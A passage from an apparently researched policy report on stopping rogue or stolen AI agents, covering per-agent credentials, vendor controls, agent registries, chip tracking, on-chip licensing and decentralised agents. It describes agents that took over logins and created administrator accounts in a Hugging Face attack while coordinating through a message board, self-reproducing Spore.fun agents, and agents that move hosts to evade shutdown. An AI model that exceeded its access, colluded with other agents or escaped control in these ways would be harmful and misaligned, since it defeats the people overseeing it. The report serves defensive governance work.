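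The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it was still a proposal when the new rule came out. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence package.

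Malaysia is planning a more limited duty. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials would then know how much hardware a data centre has, but would need other information to find out who rents it.

### A separate credential for every agent

Suspending a server stops the model on it. Cancelling a credential, such as a password or a digital key, leaves the model running but cuts it off from the services that accept that credential.

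If an agent uses the login of the employee who launched it, the logs may not show which of them did what, and cancelling the login locks the employee out too. Practitioners who spoke to IT Brew recommend giving each agent its own identity, with permissions for a specific task and credentials that expire.

One common design works like this:

1. The agent asks an identity service for access.
2. The identity service checks which agent is asking, then issues a digitally signed pass that lists what the agent may do and when the pass expires.
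3. Each database or tool checks the signature, the permissions and the time before it responds.
4. When the pass expires, the agent has to ask for another.

To revoke access, the operator tells the identity service to refuse the next request. A database that checks only the signature and the time will accept an existing pass until it expires, so revocation can be delayed by up to the pass's full lifetime. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, a pass with 15 minutes left would have allowed about 60 more recorded events. Databases can avoid this delay by checking a list of cancelled passes at every request, but they then stop working whenever the list is unavailable.

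Separate credentials also let a company with a thousand agents cut off the one that is misbehaving while the rest keep working. Sending all the agents' requests through a monitored gateway helps the company decide which one to cut off. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that unusual downloads, sudden jumps in activity and repeated permission denials are worth watching for.

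Revocation works only on credentials that somebody knows about. Cancelling the original identities of OpenAI's agents in July would not have affected the Hugging Face logins they had found or the administrator accounts they had created. An agent that loses access can also keep looking for another way in as long as it has inference, so a developer that hosts the model should halt inference when the credentials are revoked. If the weights are freely available, each potential victim has to rely on revocation and ordinary security.

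### What Microsoft's and CrowdStrike's products block

Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike both sell controls of this kind, mainly to organisations that want to manage agents on their own networks.

Microsoft starts with the computer on which an agent runs. Its Agent 365 service uses the company's security and device-management software to find agents on Windows machines. Microsoft (2026) says the service could first detect OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and that others would follow. Administrators can block common ways of running OpenClaw. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduces containers that limit what an agent can reach. According to Cloud Wars, administrators can require local agents to run inside these containers.

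CrowdStrike (2026) describes Falcon Guardian as protection for agents while they are running, together with a gateway for AI traffic. A companion product, Agentic IdP, gives each agent its own identity and grants access only for the length of a task. According to SiliconANGLE, an agent can never have more privileges than the person who started it. This limit is much less useful when that person has broad privileges, as a network administrator does.

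| Product | What it can block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 and device controls | Common ways of running recognised agents on managed Windows machines | Unrecognised agents, and machines the organisation doesn't manage |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Access beyond what the container's policy allows | Misuse of permitted access, and agents outside a container |
| CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian | Threats it detects while an agent is running | Behaviour it fails to recognise, and agents outside its coverage |
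| CrowdStrike Agentic IdP | Access after a task ends, or beyond the launching user's privileges | Stolen credentials, and systems that don't check this identity |

Neither firm's controls stop a model that runs on a third party's server. At best they keep it out of a customer's systems or limit what it can do there.

Shipley, a CrowdStrike representative, told SiliconANGLE that unique identities could have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face attack from working together. That seems optimistic, because the agents used an improvised message board and stolen credentials, and separate identities would have helped only where the systems they used checked those identities. Shipley also said CrowdStrike had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least in the form customers might expect, but CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian AIDR* advertises an announcement called "Introducing AI Kill Switch". The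 announcement may have come after the interview, or the name may refer to something narrower than a way of stopping the model itself.

### Registering every copy

A credential can show that a company's software authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible if the agent causes harm. To address this, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a registry that would link each AI system to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the legal limits on each system's authority as it acts. Their definition of an agent includes agents created by other agents and copies that an agent makes of itself. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

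Agent identifiers would give regulators someone to apply rules to, which is the first thing they lack when anyone can hold a copy of a model. Like a number plate on a car, an identifier wouldn't stop an agent, but it would make the agent's owner easier to find and an agent without one easier to notice.

Counting copies would be difficult because one set of weights can drive so many agents. A company that started 1,200 agents every hour would have to register more than 10 million a year. Only software could process that many registrations, and a fault in the software, or an agent that gained control of it, could produce valid ones. It would be more practical to register each company and have it issue traceable credentials to its own agents, much as employers issue staff passes.

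No registry can rule out unregistered copies. A thief has no reason to register a stolen model, and Blycha and colleagues include participants who stay outside the framework among the framework's limits. Registration would hinder the thief only if banks, cloud providers and other services refused unregistered agents. To do so, they would have to distinguish agents from people, which is hard if an agent has a person's login.

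### Small providers, stolen accounts, privacy and borders

Identity checks are a bigger burden for a small cloud company than for Amazon. But if the law exempts small companies, people who want to avoid the checks will go to them. The usual answer is to make the checks stricter for customers who rent more computing power. A student who wants one modest GPU for an afternoon might only need a verified payment card, while anyone who wants an eight-GPU server would have to prove who they are. If that check cost $100, it would add about 0.6% to a month's rent of about $17,500. This approach works for companies that obey the law, but not for permissionless computing markets, where there may be no company to do the checking.

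Stolen accounts are harder to deal with because they belong to real customers who have already passed the checks, so the provider has to notice a change in behaviour. A bakery that has only hosted a website shouldn't be able to order eight top-end GPUs without a second confirmation. The owner may also notice the bill, which would be about $576 a day at the same rental price. A large AI company could easily miss that amount, which makes its accounts more attractive to steal. AI models may also get better at passing the checks under a false name, a skill the UK AI Security Institute tests for.

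Monitoring what customers do with their machines would catch more misuse, but it would expose medical records, legal advice and private conversations. Ansari notes that watching individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than watching training runs does. Monitoring could also flag far more innocent customers than guilty ones, because very few customers are likely to be running a rogue system. Suppose one account in 100,000 is running one, and a detector catches 90% of such accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among every 100,000 accounts, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 and usually catch the one running a rogue system. If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it could cut off a hospital or a payroll company by mistake.

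There is a good argument for keeping customers' content private by default and relying on account records, unusual orders and complaints from victims to spot misuse. The provider could then limit a suspicious account, ask the customer to explain, and preserve evidence in case a court permits a closer look. This slower process gives a real attacker more time, but a temporary limit on the account's network traffic would reduce what they could do in that time.

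Foreign data centres are the most serious difficulty. A provider abroad may have no duty to answer an American or European regulator, and the courts that could compel it may take months. The November rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips, which many foreign data centres still buy from American firms. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce has also threatened import restrictions and other trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure may persuade a commercial provider in Singapore or Brazil to check its customers, but it will do little against a government that runs the model in its own data centre on chips it already has.

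## Tracking and restricting AI chips

Even a government that runs a model in its own data centre had to get the chips. Unlike weights and harnesses, which are files, chips are the one part of an AI system that nobody can copy. Advanced chips come from a few factories, which depend on a few suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Barnett doubts that anyone will soon find a way to do without these factories, because new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

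The finished chips are also fairly easy to find. Measured by performance, most are in relatively few large data centres, which draw a lot of power and give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments might regulate AI through its hardware, an approach known as compute governance: large training runs are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and officials can count the operations a run uses.

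*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It uses the term "compute security" for knowing reliably where high-end chips are and keeping smugglers from supplying them to terrorists and small pariah states. The comparison works well for training but less well for stolen models, because a thief can copy a model, unlike a bomb, and run it on any suitable chips they already have.

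### Barnett's plan for restraint

Barnett's plan is for governments that have concluded that further AI development is too dangerous. It has five parts:

1. Governments prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of compute.
2. They move all groups of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
3. Monitoring equipment there checks that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training or tampering with the monitors.
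4. Governments track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres.
5. They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on training models with less compute or across scattered machines.

Countries would apply these rules at home and let rivals verify their compliance, since few would follow them for long if they suspected a rival of cheating.

People could continue running existing models, which Barnett assumes are not catastrophically dangerous, and this would keep the economic cost down. If somebody had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor inference, even on clusters of a few chips, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. His plan would therefore mainly help prevent people from training a dangerous model, and would help much less against one that is already running.

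### Finding out where a chip is

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. The US government has only parts of one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS has records of what companies have shipped but usually has no record of what is in a foreign data centre now. Only a special class of approved data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

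Inspectors can check serial numbers on site, but a determined owner can fool them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators replaced servers they had already shipped with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which an owner with only replicas would struggle to do.

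Measuring signal delay is one way to check a chip's location without visiting it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A message and its reply cover the distance twice, so the chip can be at most about 100 km from the sender for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

Suppose a company exports a chip to Singapore. A trusted server there sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server receives the reply 4 ms after sending the number. If the signals travel by fibre, the chip must be within 400 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms by fibre, or 17 ms by a radio link at the speed of light. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

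The check is less precise in practice because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay, so even a chip at its approved site looks further away than it is. A 40 ms reply would show only that the chip was within 4,000 km of the server, a range that includes Hong Kong. Operators can get a better estimate by placing servers near the approved data centres and combining measurements from several of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips near the border of a restricted country need unusually high accuracy.

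The check also depends on the key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted it, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that H100s probably lack adequate protection against someone reinstalling older, flawed firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), so secure checks might require new chips.

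A chip's failure to reply is also ambiguous, because the chip could be in storage at a warehouse, or a smuggler could have unplugged it. A regulator would need a registry to notice that a chip was missing, and a deadline after which the owner had to explain why.

### Controlling what a chip does

A location check produces a report that someone still has to act on. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes adding a dedicated chip that enforces the location limit itself. Other designs would stop a processor unless it kept receiving permission to run.

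Ansari describes one such design, by a researcher named Petrie, in which small security circuits spread across the processor control its essential functions. It would work roughly like this:

1. The processor starts with an allowance for a certain amount of computation.
2. The allowance shrinks as the processor works.
3. Before it runs out, the processor generates a random number and requests a new permission code.
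4. The licensing authority signs a code that includes that number, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
5. The processor checks the signature and tops up the allowance. Without a valid code, it stops.

Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Unlike the other controls described so far, permission codes could stop a stolen model on a server whose owner refused to cooperate, provided the authority knew which chips to cut off. If each code lasted a month, however, the model could run for up to a month after the authority stopped issuing them. With hourly codes it would stop within an hour, but if the licensing service failed, so would every hospital and payroll system that relied on the same kind of chip.

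A regulator may also want to know what a chip is running. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Identifying training also doesn't help to find a runaway agent, because the agent's inference looks much like anyone else's.

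Security features inside the chip could show more directly how it is being used. H100s already have counters that track operations, memory use and power, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that on-chip methods offer the most transparency but face severe, unsolved security problems, and that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory. Ansari thinks nobody can make the hardware tamper-proof, so the realistic aim is hardware that shows evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

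| Mechanism | What it can do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories and inspections | Show whether listed chips are still there | In use, but labour-intensive |
| Delay-based location checks | Show the maximum distance from a known server | Avellar and Grunewald think they could be in place within about a year |
| Monitoring by the cloud provider | Distinguish training from other work | Usable if the provider and customer don't try to defeat it |
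| On-chip metering and permission codes | Limit or stop a chip's work | No working prototypes, according to research that Ansari cites |

Ansari cites estimates that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Customers would also need a reason to replace older chips without them.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

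The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that reveals illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act doesn't make location tracking compulsory, though news reports often say it does. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to prepare. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't require remote disabling and that the department could waive some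 of the rules.

Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and would probably not cover those already abroad unless somebody moved them again. The Act would therefore help enforce export controls but would provide a small part of what Barnett's plan requires.

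The Act is one of three chip bills awaiting passage with the annual defence package, which Congress has approved every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips of the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Barnett favours controls on such equipment because they help keep production in a few places.

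A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May, would instead pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee who helped set up fake servers would know more than most inspectors, and could report a chip that had no tracking.

The chip industry had resisted compulsory tracking. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

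Nvidia's later actions make his account more believable. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which it had originally offered as an optional way to monitor power use and faults. The software combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

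Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about the number in the higher of Barnett's two estimates for training one frontier model. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable for the requirement and didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits. Nvidia also hadn't disclosed a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

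A smuggler can choose not to install Nvidia's software on a stolen server. The missing reports could still expose the theft if Nvidia knew which chips should be reporting and investigated those that weren't. According to Wccftech, Nvidia has confirmed that the software has no kill switch. It only reads data, so it may help a regulator find a server but can't shut it down.

### How fast a fixed threshold decays

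Barnett cites a three- to sixtyfold annual fall in the training compute needed for a given level of ability, which steadily weakens any fixed limit.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, and governments prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ to leave a hundredfold margin. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, somebody could legally train the dangerous model after log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, they could do so after about 13 months.

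Governments could keep lowering the limit, but after three years at the slower rate they would have to reduce it to about 3.7 × 10²² operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip running at full speed would reach that limit in about 14 months. At the faster rate the limit would be about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, which the same chip would reach in less than 80 minutes, and a limit that low would be almost impossible to enforce.

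Sixtyfold is the highest estimate, and that rate may not last, particularly if governments restrict the research behind it. But even the slowest rate, a threefold annual reduction, is a problem for on-chip controls. They would take at least 5.5 years, and by then the reduction would compound to a factor of about 420. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

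Such limits would be hard to enforce if AI systems could do the research themselves, because officials could no longer rely on interviewing researchers or noticing when they move abroad. The systems would also do this research mostly through inference, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

### Chips that governments don't track

A tracking system can be good enough to prevent large training runs but useless for restricting inference, which needs far fewer chips. Suppose there are a million advanced chips in the world and governments track 99.5% of them. The other 5,000 would be too few for a 10,000-chip training run, but they could fill 625 eight-chip servers, each running a copy of a large model. If the world had ten million chips, the same tracking rate would leave 50,000 untracked, enough for five such training runs. Barnett therefore emphasises the number of missing chips as well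 as the percentage.

Smuggling may already have put thousands of AI chips where officials cannot track them. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $100 million would buy about 3,300 chips, so eight networks spending that much each could have obtained more than 26,000. These are reported transactions, and some of the money may have bought other equipment, but the quantities are large enough to matter for training as well as inference.

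A restricted company may also be able to use chips that never cross a border. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to provide restricted chips to China. If a customer only rented the chips remotely, a location check would correctly place the chips in Singapore and find nothing wrong.

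Legal sales are also a problem. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and new tracking features do not cover chips that buyers already own. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, and armed forces may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Satellite images and power supply records could help reveal hidden sites, but a rival government would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

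Distributed training, which some developers already use, would let small groups of chips at many sites train one model together, with each site below the size threshold for monitoring. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the threshold, or asking internet providers to look for the data transfers typical of distributed training. A lower threshold would bring many more universities and small firms under supervision, and a capable adversary might disguise the transfers.

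### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of hardware monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
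| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new paradigms and greater use of inference; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an autonomous model |

All five in the last row involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Chips fall mostly in the middle, because officials could in principle seize them or buy them back. Barnett adds that very wide proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible, although moving them into hidden facilities would be easier to reverse. The ratings are his own judgements and he doesn't state how he measured them, but the order is plausible.

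He also argues that no clear warning will precede a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Governments might not notice a threshold until they have passed it, so he wants them to act early.

The argument for acting early is strongest when delay causes permanent loss and the precaution imposes little burden. Recording where new chips go fits that description. Restricting AI research fits it much less well. The restriction would itself be burdensome, governments would have no clear sign that they had started too soon, and uncertainty about the point at which AI becomes dangerous is not evidence that the point is near.

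### Objections

The measures vary greatly in how much surveillance they involve. Avellar and Grunewald class delay checks as non-invasive because they reveal roughly where a chip is but not what it is running. Barnett's plan could involve much more surveillance, including regular interviews with AI researchers, and full access to the work running on chips if countries didn't trust the monitors. Companies would worry about trade secrets, and armed forces would have reason to fear that inspectors were spying.

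The burden would fall on honest customers too. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told CRN that buyers who had already passed proper screening now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". The government would also need more inspectors and better technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS in 2027 would close the agency's resource gap, so they want private auditors to do some of the work.

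Barnett's plan would also concentrate power. He recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies, which are easier to monitor. A university or a small country would then depend on a few firms, mostly American, for advanced computing. Barnett separately warns that AI companies may use their growing influence to resist restraint, and several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI. Publicly owned data centres, or a legal duty to serve customers on equal terms, might reduce the problem, though public ownership would give governments more power.

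Controls inside a chip also create a security risk. An attacker could steal the key that signs permission codes and keep smuggled chips running, or disable the licensing service and stop lawful chips from working. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia for questioning over concerns about its chips' verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware. Governments that distrust such functions have more reason to develop their own chips, which would reduce the concentration of supply that the whole approach depends on. A reporting tool such as Fleet Intelligence can do less than a remote off-switch, so it is less dangerous.

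The most basic objection is that restraint may not be warranted. If advanced AI is manageable, Barnett's plan would delay medical and scientific benefits for little gain. He replies that governments can preserve the option of restraint without using it, and that his immediate recommendations would impose relatively small burdens. This is convincing for chip inventories and location checks, which also help enforce existing export controls. It is less convincing for keeping chips away from small buyers, who would bear the burden immediately even if governments never used the option.

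## Open-weight and decentralised systems with no one to order

Chip controls do little about a machine that nobody tracks or a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Hu and Rong start from such cases to make the strongest argument against command and control. They think that for some AI systems there is no one a regulator could usefully order to act, and that better enforcement would not help because the problem lies in the systems' design. They describe six layers, each of which can be decentralised.

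| Layer | Centralised form | Decentralised form |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer keeps the file | Anyone can download, alter and pass on the file |
| Training | One company's data centre | Strangers' machines, joined over the internet |
| Compute | A cloud provider with named customers | A market where anyone can rent a machine from anyone |
| Harness | The provider sets the instructions and tools | Anyone can copy and rewrite it, or it changes itself |
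| Identity | A verified person or company | An anonymous person, or nobody |
| Ownership | One party can change or stop the system | Nobody holds an override |

Decentralised computing markets such as Akash and io.net take payment in cryptocurrency and use software to match buyers with sellers. Other services add trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed areas of a chip that even the machine's owner can't inspect.

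Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model, rewrites a public harness, anonymously rents a sealed machine, and gives the agent a cryptocurrency wallet whose key exists only inside that machine. The agent starts swindling pensioners. The model's publisher can't recall it, the rental marketplace has no record of the fraudster's name, and the machine's owner can't see what it is running. Hu and Rong call this an accountability gap, because the authorities can't find a responsible person to order. If the police do catch the fraudster, they face an incapacitation gap, because the fraudster kept no means of stopping the agent and so can't obey an order to stop it.

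Hu and Rong also consider a legal fix, the "Algorithmic Corporation" proposed by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, which people would own and AI systems would operate. Anyone harmed would then have someone to sue, but the owners might pay for the harm and still be unable to stop the agent.

### Tornado Cash

Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer rather than an AI system. It pools deposits and pays them out again, which hides who paid whom. It runs through smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain, and nobody can alter the ones that do the mixing. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept processing transactions.

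American courts have not settled how far developers are legally responsible for code like this. In August 2025 a jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but deadlocked on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked to retry him on those two counts in October 2026, while Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction. Storm argues that he wrote open-source software and did not control what others did with it. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, lifted the sanctions in 2025, and has since acknowledged that mixers can have lawful uses, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

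The sanctions had a large effect while they lasted. Two studies cited by Hu and Rong, one of them published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transactions fell sharply as intermediaries complied, although the contracts were unaffected. Hu and Rong treat these findings as confirmation that the code was out of reach. But the drop in transactions also shows that a government can greatly reduce the use of a system it can't switch off.

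Anonymity also protects people less than the accountability gap suggests. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixer, Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Such tracing helps to punish people afterwards, but it is usually too slow to stop an agent that is already doing harm.

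Tornado Cash is a poor model for an AI agent in two respects. Its contracts are small programs, and thousands of computers each hold a copy and can run it. A language model needs far too much computation for that, so it has to run on particular servers, which their owners can unplug. A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides what a server is doing but can't stop the owner from turning it off. The contracts also need no income, since each user pays the network's fee for a transaction, so Tornado Cash kept running after a sharp fall in business. An agent on a rented server has to keep paying rent, and a similar fall could shut it down.

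### Spore.fun

Hu and Rong say one AI system, Spore.fun, combines all six layers. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, a computing network that uses TEEs, launched it in December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X and pays for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token doesn't reach that value in time, typically 14 days, the agent is supposed to destroy itself.

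Hu and Rong (2026) write that even the people who deployed these agents can't inspect them, seize their funds or end their execution. Their earlier paper, *Spore in the Wild* (2025), contradicts the last of these claims. It studied the agents' posts and transactions over four months, drew on interviews with two of the core developers, and found that the developers had a kill switch that could terminate any agent at will. The developers also had to rewrite the launch procedure twice, because automated traders were buying up each new token the moment it appeared, which wiped out the first generation of launches.

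Other people could also interfere with the agents. X could suspend their accounts, and it required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools. Domain registrars and the markets that traded the tokens could cut agents off. People who held a parent's token voted on the characteristics of its offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). Phala advertises that its own servers run the agents, so they had a named host.

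The agents reproduced without a person approving each new agent, producing 13 descendants over four generations. By May 2025 all 13 were gone. The original agent survived with about $114,000 in its wallet, enough to rent an eight-GPU server for about six and a half months. On 27 November 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* valued the whole supply of the agent's token at about $61,600, 99.92% below its peak, and showed less than seven cents of trading in the previous 24 hours. The price doesn't show whether the agent is still running, but it could hardly pay for a server by selling tokens in that market.

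Other live agents have also had trouble earning money. *OpenLife* (2026), an observational study of agents on the open internet, found that the agents started little activity on their own. It attributes this partly to their software and partly to there being almost no way for them to earn money in the outside world.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless think agents that pay for and extend their own operation are possible in the near term. Venice.ai already sells the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners. An agent could therefore buy inference without passing an identity check, but it would still depend on Venice.ai, which a regulator could order to introduce accounts or refuse certain requests.

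Whether anyone can stop such an agent also depends on who holds its keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) claims that nobody can stop agents running in trusted execution environments, but it also describes a human principal who holds the owner keys, sets the agent's objective and takes the profit. A court that identified this person could order them to use the keys.

### Training without a data centre

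Of Hu and Rong's two examples of decentralised training, Covenant-72B is better evidence about building a model from scratch, because its contributors trained it from the start. INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, used reinforcement learning across a network that anyone could join. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and developers normally apply it to a model already trained on text.

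Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the training worked:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for about 20 minutes on an assigned share of the text.
2. The participant's software works out how the weights have changed, compresses that record more than 146-fold and uploads it.
3. A program called a validator tests whether the changes improve the model, and selects up to 20 contributions. This also helps to exclude people who copy others' work.
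4. Every participant downloads the selected changes, averages them and starts the next round.

Exchanging the changes took about 70 seconds, so the machines spent roughly 94.5% of their time on training. This solves much of the communication problem that once confined large training runs to a single building. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of about 17 per round.

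Participants needed more computing power than a hobbyist would have. The organisers expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so a full round used about 160. Everyone uploaded their changes to storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and the organisers adjusted the training settings when progress stalled. A government could have ordered Cloudflare to close the storage, or Covenant AI, the company behind the project, to stop the validator. The participants might then have rebuilt the project elsewhere, but the training run depended on identifiable firms. Only the finished model cannot be recalled, because Covenant AI published it for anyone to download.

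Covenant-72B is also far behind the leading models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a little over half as many as Llama 2. The method therefore looks efficient, and the main limit is the number of chips. A run a hundred times larger would need about 16,000 B200s for the same length of time, and people who can contribute that many chips are easier to trace.

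The best open-weight models, which come from well-funded companies with their own clusters, are much more capable than Covenant-72B. They still trail the best closed models, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 could already complete Anthropic's simplified self-replication test. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare for abilities that first appear in closed models, but it doesn't permanently keep those abilities from the public.

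### How much of the argument applies to open weights

Hu and Rong's conclusions apply differently to an open-weight model that a person runs and to an agent that sustains itself.

| Claim | Open-weight model with a human operator | Self-sustaining agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | True | True if the weights are public or stolen |
| There is no one to order | False, though officials may not find the operator | True of the operator, but not of the hosts and payment companies it uses |
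| The person addressed can't stop the system | True of the developer, but the operator can stop their own copy | True of whoever launched it, if they kept no override |
| Cutting off money has no effect | False if the operator rents machines | False while the agent has to buy computing |

Most open-weight models are in the middle column. A hospital that runs one on its own servers has an address, managers and a power switch, and it still controls its copy even though the developer doesn't. With any open-weight model, however, the developer's safeguards are unreliable once other people have the file. Hu and Rong cite a review by Casper and colleagues (2026), which concludes that the standard tools for closed models, such as request filters and central monitoring, give no reliable assurance for open-weight ones.

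Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralisation at several layers compounds until no single intervention can govern the system. This gets an important point backwards, because an agent depends on every layer and a regulator may therefore need to disable only one. If the weights, harness and wallet are all out of reach but the server belongs to a company in Frankfurt, an order to that company will stop the agent on that server.

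Their best answer is that the agent, or someone helping it, can replace whatever it loses. An agent on an ordinary cloud server could move to a decentralised market when a government applies pressure. In practice, containment then depends on how quickly officials can find each new host compared with how quickly the agent can replace it. Finding a host through a court could take weeks, which favours the agent, but each move requires money and a working backup.

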